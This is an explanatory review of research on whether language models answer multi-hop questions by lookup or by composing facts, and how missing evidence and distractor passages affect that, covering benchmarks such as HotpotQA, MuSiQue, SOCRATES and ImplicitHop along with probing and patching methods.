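# How missing evidence and distractors affect whether language models recall facts or reason in several steps

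## What is the difference between looking up an answer and composing one?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and stores many facts in them. These facts make up the model's parametric memory. A user can also supply facts by placing documents before the question, and this text is called the context. Many deployed systems automatically search for documents and paste them into the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. The search often returns useless documents and misses needed ones, so how a model responds in each case matters.

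Some questions need more than one fact to answer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) study queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They write each fact as a triple: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Each fact a model must use to reach the answer is a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The bridge entity is Lennon, who connects the two facts but isn't named in the question.

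Composition means finding Lennon first and then using him to find Ono. Lookup means getting to Ono in one step, from memory or from a single passage. Both give the same output, but they fail in different cases. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns that X has become president. The model can repeat the news and knows that X is married to Y, but it may still fail to name the president's spouse. A model that composed reliably would be able to name the spouse as soon as it learned the news.

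Calling a question multi-hop does not establish whether a model looked up the answer or composed it. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) defines a question as multi-hop if more than one of the supplied texts is needed to entail the answer. If no set of the texts entails an answer, the correct output is "unanswerable". This definition concerns only the question and its documents, so a model can answer a multi-hop question correctly and still skip a hop.

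### Five routes to "Yoko Ono"

The model may have memorized the answer to the whole question. Biran and colleagues point out that a network could treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and retrieve Ono without recalling Lennon. A looser association would also be enough, since people who write about the song often mention her. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking for the anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located. "Washington" probably appears often near "The Star-Spangled Banner" in training text, so the model need not work out where the university is.

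When the prompt includes documents, a model can sometimes guess the answer from one passage. Suppose the question is who married the performer of *Imagine*, and the prompt includes a biography of Lennon with the sentence "In 1969 he married Yoko Ono". If no other passage mentions a marriage, a model that matches "spouse" to "married" gets the answer without checking who performed the song. Such a cue is called a shortcut because it gives the right answer without the composition that the question was meant to require. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts in a widely used test. One question is about the title that a football body awarded in 1992 to the father of the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel. Only one passage mentions such an award, so a model can answer without identifying the father. Of 50 similar questions that they sampled, 26 had a cue of this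 kind.

When a model composes an answer from the prompt, it combines facts from two passages. To name the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, for example, it takes Lennon's name from a passage that says he performed the song, then uses it to find Ono's name in a passage that says he married her. Because the model also has this famous couple in memory, a correct answer is little evidence that it combined the passages. Detkov and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every entity in the prompt an invented name.

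In closed-book composition, the model has no documents and must join facts from memory. It can write out the intermediate step before it answers ("The performer was John Lennon; his spouse was..."), which is called a chain of thought, or it can join the facts inside the network and output only the answer, which is called latent composition. Biran and colleagues found traces of latent composition in several open models. Lennon became readable from the network's internal state in its early layers, at the last word of "the performer of Imagine". Ono appeared at the end of the query, generally in later layers. A layer can only use the facts it has access to, so if Lennon emerges late, the remaining layers may lack the fact about his marriage. A model can therefore fail on the combined question even when it retrieves each fact perfectly well alone, as Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) report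 in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*.

The last route combines one fact from the prompt with one from memory. The prompt states that Lennon performed *Imagine*, and the model recalls whom he married. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds such questions around invented people, so the model can't already know the fact in the prompt. In its example, the prompt states that "Z-man" was born on Earth, and the model has to recall the Earth's shape to answer a question about the shape of the planet he was born on.

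In addition to all five, a model can be right by luck. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts correct answers that models gave without enough evidence in the prompt. Some were memorised, and in others the model filled gaps in the evidence from memory. The rest included answers to yes/no questions, where a random guess is right half the time, and to questions with only two candidates. A model is unlikely to guess "Yoko Ono" by chance, but many test questions are easier to guess.

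### The standard test

A typical multi-hop test gives the model a question and several documents. A few are gold documents, each stating one of the facts needed to answer the question. The rest are distractors, which do not help to answer it. In HotpotQA, the test that Jiang and Bansal examined, each question comes with two gold documents and eight distractors. The dataset's makers chose distractors whose wording overlapped with the question. The question writers never saw these distractors, so they could not make sure that both gold documents were necessary.

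In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) tried to close that gap by chaining single-hop questions together. They kept a pair only if trained models did badly on the second question when the first answer was removed from it. Their dataset has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs. They found distractors by searching with the single-hop questions after deleting the intermediate answers. For the *Imagine* question, they would search for performers and spouses without Lennon's name, which should return paragraphs about other songs and other marriages.

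They also made an unanswerable version of each question by removing every paragraph that contains the answer to one of its hops. A model scores zero on the pair if it misjudges whether the evidence is sufficient for either version. *ConRAG* (2026) still uses MuSiQue, along with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a test with ten paragraphs per question.

### Kinds of context

Experiments vary the context given with the question, and one prompt can combine several of the kinds of context below. For example, a context may lack a gold document and also contain many distractors.

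| Kind of context | Example for the *Imagine* question | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "John Lennon performed Imagine." "John Lennon married Yoko Ono." | Both needed facts |
| Incomplete | "John Lennon married Yoko Ono." | One needed fact; the other must come from memory |
| Contradicting memory | "Paul McCartney performed Imagine." | A premise that leads to a different spouse |
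| Related but useless | "Imagine is in the key of C major." | The right topic, no needed fact |
| Distractor chain | "Paul Simon performed Graceland." "Paul Simon married Edie Brickell." | The same relations, leading to a rival answer |
| Unrelated | "Cement hardens when it reacts with water." | Sense, but nothing to do with the question |
| Random | "lamp seven oblique" | No coherent content |

Researchers use the same labels for different kinds of context. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides contexts into golden, counterfactual, related, irrelevant and random, where "random" means an arbitrary token or short string. In *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026), a random document is a whole passage drawn by chance from 21 million Wikipedia passages. Such a passage is ordinary prose, so it belongs under "unrelated" in the table. The meaning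 of "related" also varies. In *NOVA* (2026), it covers passages that share the question's topic or keywords but lack the needed details. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, it covers statements of the same relation for another entity, such as "The capital of France is Paris" before a question about Germany. A sentence like that can serve as a worked example of the task, so it may not be a distractor.

Applying labels from single-hop work to multi-hop questions creates a more serious mismatch. Mazuryk and colleagues, who study questions with one gold passage, call a retrieved passage distracting if it resembles the question but does not contain the answer. By that rule, the passage "John Lennon performed Imagine" is a distractor because it does not mention Yoko Ono, even though it is a gold document for the two-hop question.

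Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, whether or not that answer is true. A prompt stating that McCartney performed *Imagine* and naming McCartney's wife would qualify. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this sort of clash between a prompt and what the model has learned a context-memory conflict. Standard tests can also lack the information needed to answer their questions. When Joren and colleagues had a language model judge the supposedly answerable MuSiQue questions, it rated 55.4% of the contexts insufficient. Its ratings matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole figure.

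### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that incomplete or distracting contexts make models rely less on lookup and more on composition. Lookup fails if a needed fact is missing or if several passages seem to contain the answer, so the model must compose the answer instead.

Jiang and Bansal added distractors, documents that fit the shortcut but give a false answer, so that matching keywords leads to two candidates and only the first hop can decide between them. Trivedi and colleagues express the underlying idea in probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that a model gets a single hop right when it has the previous answer, and *r* the chance that it gets the last hop right without one. If the hops are independent, composing *k* of them succeeds with probability at most *p*^*k*. Answering the last hop alone succeeds with probability up to *r*, however many hops there are. Composing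 is the better strategy only when *r* < *p*^*k*.

If *p* = 0.9 and the question takes two hops, composition succeeds up to 81% of the time. If the prompt mentions only one marriage, a guess from that passage may do better. If it mentions three, a blind pick among them is right a third of the time, so composition does much better. But this assumes that the extra passages don't change *p*. If they also confuse the model and *p* drops to 0.5, composition succeeds only 25% of the time, which is worse than the blind pick. Much of the dispute is over whether distractors lower the success rate of composition more than that of guessing.

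The effect of withholding a fact depends on which fact is withheld. Removing Lennon's biography also removes Yoko Ono's name from the prompt, so the model can't get it from any passage. If the passage on who performed *Imagine* is removed instead, the model can still guess her name from the biography as well as before. In both cases, the model can compose the answer only if it remembers the missing fact, but it could also recall a memorised answer to the whole question, so a missing document does not by itself rule out lookup.

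A model might do at least four other things, including guessing and relying on memory. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, report that language models tend to guess at random when distracting premises surround the two they need. Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, removed the first gold document and interpret many of the answers that were still correct as coming from memory. That result is ambiguous, because the model could be recalling the whole answer or just the missing hop, and the second would be composition.

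The model might abstain, which Joren and colleagues regard as the right response when the prompt and its memory together don't provide enough information. They find, though, that models often give a wrong answer instead. Alternatively, the model might get worse at both lookup and composition. Cheng and colleagues find that models tend to neglect their stored knowledge once any context is present, even if it is irrelevant, and Kukreja and colleagues find that an unrelated sentence can weaken the recall of a single fact. Composing an answer from memory requires two such recalls, so weaker recall would make composition worse too.

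Higher accuracy would not confirm the hypothesis either. Mazuryk and colleagues reran experiments in which random documents had seemed to improve answers, and the benefit shrank or vanished with small changes to the instructions and the permitted answer length. A larger share of composed answers could also be misleading. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly by lookup and 30 by composition. If distractors cut the correct lookups to 20 and left the rest unchanged, composition would rise from 37.5% to 60% of correct answers even though the model composed no more often. To support the hypothesis, researchers need to find cases where the model switches from lookup to composition, which requires tests that separate composed answers from shortcuts.

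### In the prompt or in training

A missing fact or a distractor can affect a model during training or later, through the prompt. Once training is finished, the weights are fixed, so the model gets no feedback on whether a shortcut worked and can't acquire a skill it lacks. At most, the prompt can make it more likely to use one of the methods its weights already support. A chain of thought gives it more room to use those methods, since each step it writes becomes part of the text it reads next, but doesn't change the weights.

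Training changes the model's weights. If keyword matching keeps producing wrong answers, the training procedure penalises it, and the inequality above then affects what the model learns. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) makes the strong claim that masking evidence drives compositional generalisation, meaning success on new combinations of familiar steps. Its task is artificial. The system applies a chain of arithmetic operations to a number, wrapping around at 17, so that 2 becomes 16, then 1, then 15. But a model rewarded for correct answers to questions whose evidence is missing may simply learn to answer without evidence.

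Guo and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on two-hop problems with distracting premises. For a long stretch it guessed at random, much as the large pretrained models did when their prompts included such premises. Then it abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

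## How can researchers tell whether a correct answer was composed?

The output "Yoko Ono" looks the same whichever route produced it, so researchers have to infer the route. They ask the model about each hop separately, delete parts of the question or its documents, replace real names with invented ones, or inspect the network's internal state. Each method rules out only some routes. Several date from a time when models remembered far fewer facts, which changes what their results mean.

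### The compositionality gap

A model that doesn't know who performed *Imagine* can get the two-hop question wrong even if it is good at composing facts. Ofir Press and colleagues therefore tested the single hops first. They then took the multi-hop questions whose single hops a model had answered correctly and measured the share it still answered wrongly, which they called the compositionality gap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this measure to describe a persistent difference between recalling facts and composing them.

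Suppose a model attempts 1,000 two-hop questions and is also asked about each hop separately. It gets both hops right for 640 of the questions. It answers 384 of those 640 two-hop questions correctly and 256 wrongly, so the compositionality gap is 256/640, or 40%. The other 360 questions don't count, because the model was missing at least one of the facts.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) describes the gap more loosely, as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. That is a different quantity, because accuracy can drop even when a model never fails to compose. In the example, a model that composed perfectly and never guessed would answer 640 of the 1,000 questions correctly, so its accuracy would drop by 16 points, from 80% to 64%.

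The gap between recalling single facts and combining them can be very large. Karmim and colleagues asked models for the birthday of a person's friend, who was one of 100,000 people. For a held-out group, the models almost always failed this question even when they could name the friend and give the friend's birthday. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model completed a simple sentence about a person's birth year correctly at least 99% of the time. When the models first had to identify another person without writing down who it was, most scored close to random guessing. Only the largest ones, with 8 billion weights, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text (a token is a word or part of one) removed most of their advantage over guessing.

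Even so, a large gap can come from unreliable recall rather than failed composition. *Composition Collapse* points out that a model may answer a single-hop question correctly once without being able to recall the fact reliably. If a model recalls each of two facts independently on 90% of attempts, it recalls both on only 81%, so about 19% of its two-hop answers will lack at least one fact. The paper's remedy is to ask for each fact in several wordings and to test composition only on facts that the model gives consistently.

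The opposite error matters more for telling lookup from composition. A model that has memorised that *Imagine* goes with Yoko Ono answers the two-hop question correctly without composing anything, and this shrinks the gap.

### Filtering out the questions a model could guess

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues checked the questions that Press and colleagues had written about celebrities against Dolma, a public collection of training text. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. This was true of 100% of the questions about the capital of a celebrity's country. A single shared document doesn't prove that a model memorised the link, but it leaves memorisation as a possible explanation for a correct answer.

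Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to close this gap. They started from pairs of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and discarded pairs in which the first entity has an obvious direct link to the answer. One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but she was also born there, so a model could reach the answer without working out the year.

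They then searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document. This cut roughly 100,000 questions to 7,232.

The last filter depends on the model under test. The researchers give the model the full question and versions with key information missing, such as the Olympics question with "the person" in place of Johansson's name. If the model answers both the full question and a stripped version correctly, it might have guessed, so they drop the question for that model. They also drop answers that list several candidates and answers that write out the bridge ("1984, United States"), which amounts to a short chain of thought.

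Their score, latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions the model answers correctly among the remaining questions whose single hops it knows. The invented model above got 384 of 640 right. If 200 of those correct answers were guessable, removing them from both counts gives a latent composability of 184/440, or 42%, compared with 60% without the filter. The guessing filter removes only correct answers, including any the model composed but could also have guessed, so the score tends to be too low.

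On SOCRATES, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, scored 7.6% and 8.4% when they could not write out their reasoning. When GPT-4o could write it out, it composed 92.8% of the answers. Latent scores, which are those without written reasoning, averaged about three times as high on a comparison set that lacked the safeguards in SOCRATES.

Both models scored above 80% when the bridge was a country, but around 6% when it was a year. The overall scores are low because they mostly reflect the year questions. After questions whose entities share a document were removed, 6,975 of the remaining 7,232 had a year as the bridge. Only 166 had a country, so the high score for countries is based on few questions.

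SOCRATES can't exclude every memorised answer, because the companies behind most of these models don't publish their training data. For OLMo, an open model, Yang and colleagues could check every training sequence. They found 110 questions for which OLMo had learned both hops at some point in training and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these two-hop questions correctly at some point, 12 of them after learning the single hops. The first entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. These results are strong evidence of latent composition in a small minority of cases.

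### A reader that sees one paragraph at a time

SOCRATES questions come without documents. When the prompt does include documents, the model may find the answer in a single passage. Researchers can measure how often this works by building a system that can only answer from one passage at a time. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) did this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, using BERT, a language model from 2018. Their system read each of the ten HotpotQA paragraphs separately, so it could not use what it found in one to interpret another. For each paragraph, it proposed an answer and scored how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then chose the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

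It scored 67.08 F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The best multi-hop system in the comparison scored 69.76.

One question shows how the reader could find an answer without taking every hop. It asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The intended first hop is to find that the reserve protects bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five tokens, starting at the question word, the reader still scored 52.13.

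People could also skip the first hop. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 with one gold paragraph missing. Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 could be solved in one hop because the distractors were weak, which suggested that better distractors might force readers to use both hops.

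To find better distractors, they took 50 Wikipedia paragraphs with wording similar to the question and kept the eight that their own reader rated most likely to contain the answer. The reader's score fell to 46.84. After they retrained the reader on training questions with distractors chosen the same way, its score on the new test rose to 60.10.

The retrained reader still couldn't join two paragraphs, so it must have learned other cues for picking the right one, perhaps from regularities in how the researchers had chosen the distractors. Someone who saw only those three scores could mistake this for learning to compose. A model's recovery after training on distractors is therefore weak evidence of composition unless a one-paragraph reader with the same training fails to recover.

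### Disconnected reasoning

A model that reads only one paragraph at a time can show whether a test can be answered without combining facts, but a more capable model might combine them even when it doesn't have to. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a probe that works on any model. It tests for what they call disconnected reasoning, in which a model finds each needed fact without using the others.

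For the *Imagine* question, the probe runs the model twice, first without the passage that says Lennon performed the song, then without the passage about his marriage. It takes the answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is "Yoko Ono", the model reached it without seeing both facts together, so the probe counts the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning.

With more than two facts, the probe tries every way of dividing them into two groups. There are 2^(*n*−1) − 1 ways to divide *n* facts, so a four-hop question has seven. The model fails if any of these divisions yields the answer. For each question, the probe takes the lower of the model's score on the full documents and its score on the divided ones. Subtracting that from the full score leaves the part that disconnected reasoning can't explain.

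XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points of that remained after discounting disconnected reasoning. A much simpler and older network had about as many points left, so most of the apparent progress between the two came from better disconnected reasoning. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the probe on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. As expected, it scored almost the same on the full and divided documents.

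Still, the probe measures what a model can do with half the evidence. A model might take the shortcut when a passage is missing but compose the answer when it has every passage. The remaining correct answers may not be composed either, since disconnected reasoning is only one way of failing to combine facts.

Memorised facts are a bigger problem when the probe is used on current models. Trivedi and colleagues note that it unfairly penalises a model that already knows a missing fact and connects it properly to the rest. This may have been a minor concern in 2019, but a current model almost certainly knows who performed *Imagine*. Deleting that passage doesn't remove the fact from the model's memory, so the probe would count a composed answer as disconnected. The same ambiguity affects every test that deletes evidence and then counts correct answers.

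### Paired questions and the making of MuSiQue

Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a test that removes evidence but gives no credit for answering correctly without it. A model that composes its answers should detect when the facts no longer connect. The test therefore presents each question twice, once with all the facts it needs and once with one of them missing. As in MuSiQue, one wrong judgement about whether a context is sufficient reduces the score to zero. The test also removes an unneeded paragraph from the complete version, so that length doesn't reveal which version is complete.

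XLNet, trained to do as well as possible by disconnected reasoning, scored 59.8 F1 on the ordinary test but only 40.7 on the new one. The second score is still well above zero because a model can sometimes detect whether each fact is present without connecting the facts.

MuSiQue's unanswerable twin questions were developed from this test. The same group filtered out second hops that models could answer without the bridge entity, and only 26.5% of the candidates passed. They also required the first hop to be hard to answer without documents. They split the data so that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set reappeared in the test set.

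Trivedi and colleagues tested these choices with a one-paragraph model much like Min's. The model scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. When they rebuilt MuSiQue without the filter on connected hops, the score rose to 59.2. When they instead split the questions at random, it rose to 85.1, which suggests that most of what looked like reading was memory of the training questions. Adding the unanswerable twins cut the one-paragraph model's test score from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best multi-hop model's from 52.3 to 34.8.

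A high score on such pairs is good evidence that a model keeps track of whether the evidence is complete, but weaker evidence about how it reached its answer. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that supplies the missing fact from memory and answers correctly gets zero for the pair.

The filters have also become less effective over time. In 2021, a model that saw only the questions scored 4.6 F1 on MuSiQue. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) cite a score of more than 26 F1 for Llama-3.3-70B, also without documents. Current models may easily recall answers that no model could in 2021.

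### Replacing real names with invented ones

Invented names keep memorised facts out of a test, as in ImplicitHop. Gu and colleagues build the same world twice, once with real names and once with invented ones, to measure how much memorised facts contribute.

The researchers took a connected set of facts from Wikidata and renamed every person, place and organisation in it, keeping each one's type and its links to the others. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. All dates shift by 39 years. A language model wrote documents about the invented world, and the researchers then made a second set by restoring the real names, so the two sets match almost sentence for sentence. They asked a model to guess the real subject of each invented page and discarded the pages whose subject it identified.

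The result is 1,200 pairs of multi-hop questions with the same structure. "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" becomes a question about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis. The knowledge advantage gap is the score with real names minus the score with invented ones. For GPT-5-mini, the F1 scores were:

| What the model receives | Real names | Invented names | Knowledge advantage gap |
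|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Documents from one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Documents from repeated searches, with reasoning in between | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| All gold documents plus distractors, ten in total | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

Without documents (first row), the model scored almost nothing in the invented world, which confirms that the renaming worked. When it had everything it needed (last row), it did no better with real names than with invented ones. The two-point difference is within the margin of error, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model, did 9.2 points worse with real names. Gu and colleagues attribute such results to remembered facts that interfere with reading the documents.

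The two middle rows are harder to interpret because part of the gap comes from worse searching. The search system itself depends on a language model, and it found fewer of the needed documents in the invented world. With one search, the top five results included 56% of the needed documents for real names and 45% for invented ones.

A high score on questions with invented names rules out both a memorised answer and memorised hops, which no other test of answers does as cleanly. But a model could still use shortcuts inside the documents. For instance, the renaming preserves links between names, so the namesake of the city Metronis is called Altheon Metronis. If no other city in the prompt shares its name with a person, a model could find him without learning where Derek Veylan was born. Tests with invented names therefore also need good distractors.

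The gap is also a net figure. If memory helps on 50 questions and does equal harm on another 50, the gap is zero even though the model used its memory on 100 questions. When the model answers real-name questions without documents, researchers can't tell from the score whether it recalled whole answers or composed them from remembered facts.

### Looking inside the network

All the tests so far use a model's answers to infer how it reached them. In probing, researchers look for the bridge entity in the network's internal state. In one version, called Patchscopes, they copy the state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into a different prompt and see whether the model then produces "1984".

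Yang and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B on questions for which the model knew each single hop. The bridge appeared more often when it was a country than a year, which matches the pattern in the scores. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of such work, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) take this result to mean that models skip the bridge entirely when they use a shortcut. A comparison between countries and years is not enough to support that conclusion.

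Evidence that a model recalled the bridge entity doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer. Pan and colleagues describe Llama 2 models that reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop. A model could also retrieve Lennon but get Ono from a direct association with the song.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the bridge entity to reach its answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. For example, they could take the state at "the performer of Graceland" and insert it at "the performer of Imagine" in a question about the performer's spouse. If the answer changes from Yoko Ono to Edie Brickell, Paul Simon's wife, the state carried information that the second hop depended on. In a variant of this method, Biran and colleagues copied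 a state from a late layer back to an earlier one. This corrected some wrong answers, which supports their view that the bridge had emerged too late for the remaining layers to use.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applied patching to a model that reasons in a series of internal states before it answers. In a two-step calculation, the researchers changed one of the input numbers, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the internal states from the original run. The model gave the correct answer again, so those states held the intermediate result. With four or more steps, the researchers could no longer read the full series of intermediate results.

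Failing to find a bridge is also inconclusive, because the model may have skipped it or stored it in a form the probe can't read. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that the hops line up with successive layers, so a bridge in an unexpected layer doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. Both methods need access to the network's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

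### Why a drop in accuracy is ambiguous

Many experiments on missing evidence and distractors report only how accuracy changed. Suppose a model answers about 80% of two-hop questions correctly, and adding distractors cuts this to about 50%. At least three explanations are consistent with this drop.

The model may have used lookup both before and after the distractors were added. If so, it now often picks the wrong passage because several mention a marriage, where at first only one did. This happened with Min's reader, whose score fell by 20 points even though it couldn't compose before or after the change.

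Alternatively, the model may have composed its answers throughout. If it got each of the two hops right 90% of the time, it answered 81% of the questions correctly. If the extra text lowers its success on each hop to 70%, its accuracy on the questions falls to 49%.

The model may instead have switched from lookup to composition. It answered 80% of questions correctly by lookup, the distractors made lookup useless, and it now composes answers with 70% success on each hop. Only this history fits the hypothesis that distractors push models towards composition, but its accuracy figures are the same as those of the other two. Steady accuracy is no more informative, because a model could switch methods and happen to do equally well with both.

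To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to test how the model reaches its answers to the same questions with and without distractors. One way is to change the bridge entity, which links the two hops of a question. Suppose the question asks for the spouse of the singer who performed a certain song. The prompt names two invented singers, gives each a spouse, and says that the first singer performed the song. The researcher then edits that one passage so that the second singer performed it. A model that composes its answer from the prompt should switch to the second singer's spouse, while a model that ignores the passage should not. If more answers follow the edit with distractors than without them, the distractors have made the model rely more on the first hop, from song to singer, regardless of their effect on accuracy.

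## Do models compose facts better from the prompt or from memory?

To interpret a drop in accuracy when a document is missing, one needs to know how well the model composes facts when it has all of them. This depends mostly on whether the facts are in the prompt or in the model's parameters. When models must answer without a chain of thought, they combine facts from the prompt far more reliably than facts from memory, though both kinds of composition break down after a few hops.

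### The same kind of chain in both places

Detkov and colleagues made the most direct comparison in October 2026. For ImplicitHop, they built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, using 30 relations that have a single value, such as director, father and year of birth. One two-hop question asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They removed chains in which a model could skip a hop, either because Wikidata directly linked two non-neighbouring entities or because one entity's name contained the name of a later one. They kept 200 chains of each length.

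Three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, answered with reasoning switched off, under three conditions:

- **Prompt only.** The prompt stated the facts under invented names, among 16 distractor chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the chain from its start.
- **Memory only.** The prompt contained no supporting facts. The researchers used a chain only if the model had answered a separate question about each of its facts correctly.
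- **Both.** The prompt stated the facts under their real names, among 16 real distractor chains.

Using only facts in the prompt, all three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of three-hop questions correctly. From memory, they answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions correctly, although they had memorized every fact.

Composition from the prompt also has a limit. Kimi, the strongest of the three on long chains, got 99% right at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek was down to chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. Each extra hop lowered Kimi's accuracy by more than the one before, which looks more like a network running out of layers. Independent errors at each hop can't explain this pattern, because a constant risk per hop that gave Kimi's 1% error rate at three hops would give only about 2% at six.

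When the prompt used real names, models answered 36–71% of six-hop questions correctly, compared with 4–29% when it used invented names and 2–6% from memory. The accuracy with real names is more than the sum of the other two. Even if the models had answered entirely different questions from memory and from the prompt with invented names, the best scores would add up to only 35%. One explanation is that memory helps a model follow the chain in the prompt, perhaps by letting it cross two hops in one step.

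Another possible cause is that real names help a model guess. A chain that starts with an American film probably ends somewhere American, and a model that has learned this pattern can rule out many of the 16 distractors. The filter removed direct links in Wikidata but not loose associations like this one. Recall of whole answers seems a less likely cause. *MemoReason* (2026) tests whether models use stored facts instead of reasoning over a prompt, and concludes that direct recall is not the main memorisation bias in recent models.

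When an experiment removes a document from a prompt with real names, the model was probably already relying partly on memory, so its original score doesn't measure how well it composes facts from the prompt alone.

### Why random graphs are so much harder

Detkov and colleagues also gave models a random network of 50–60 nodes as a list of connections ("AB-CD, YE-LY"). Each node had a meaningless two-letter label and three connections on average. The questions were about the nodes whose shortest path from a starting node was one, two or three steps long.

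| Task | One step away | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a given node is at that distance | 93–100% | 49–56% at three steps, close to chance |
| Name one node at that distance | 99–100% | 9–40% at two steps, 12–24% at three |
| Count the nodes at that distance | 43–69% | At most 16% |
| List all the nodes at that distance | 71–100% | At most 12% |

Twelve other models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, showed the same pattern. Some of these scores are no better than guessing. In a network of this size and density, roughly eight nodes lie exactly two steps from the start, so a random guess would be right about one time in seven. At three steps, it would be right about one time in four.

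The same models were perfect on two-hop chains, so their trouble with the network can't be a general inability to use one fact to find another. The two tasks differ in at least three ways. First, a question about the director of *Jaws* specifies the relation to follow at each hop, and only one fact in the prompt fits, whereas a node in the network has several neighbours and nothing in the question picks one out. Second, the word "exactly" means the model must also rule out direct neighbours, because a node it reaches in two steps may also be one step away. Third, many of the irrelevant connections in the network branch off the correct path, whereas the distractor chains never touch the chain the model has to follow.

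Detkov and colleagues didn't vary these features separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. Still, the comparison suggests that two-hop tasks with the facts in the prompt vary in difficulty. A model may succeed despite 16 separate distractor chains but fail when the distractors share entities with the chain it needs.

Smaller models can fail even without distractor chains or branching networks. The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* has just seven sentences: three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and the question. Even the largest models reached only about 50% on it, and guessing among the three years is right a third of the time. Models therefore also have to learn to compose facts from the prompt, and a small model in a study may do very little composition for distractors to increase or reduce.

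### How far leading models get from memory

Composition from memory has improved quickly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The facts are real, but the combinations are odd enough that a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

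Users can't turn reasoning off in Gemini's interface. Greenblatt worked around this by starting the model's reply for it and marking any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. He sees a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated the score.

Part of Gemini's performance came from adding text that contained no information. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, its accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Repeating the question helped other models about as much. Irrelevant text can therefore improve latent composition, probably because the extra tokens let the network do more computation before it has to answer. This is not good evidence that irrelevant text pushes models away from lookup, because the prompt had no passage to look the answer up in and the numbers introduced no competing answers.

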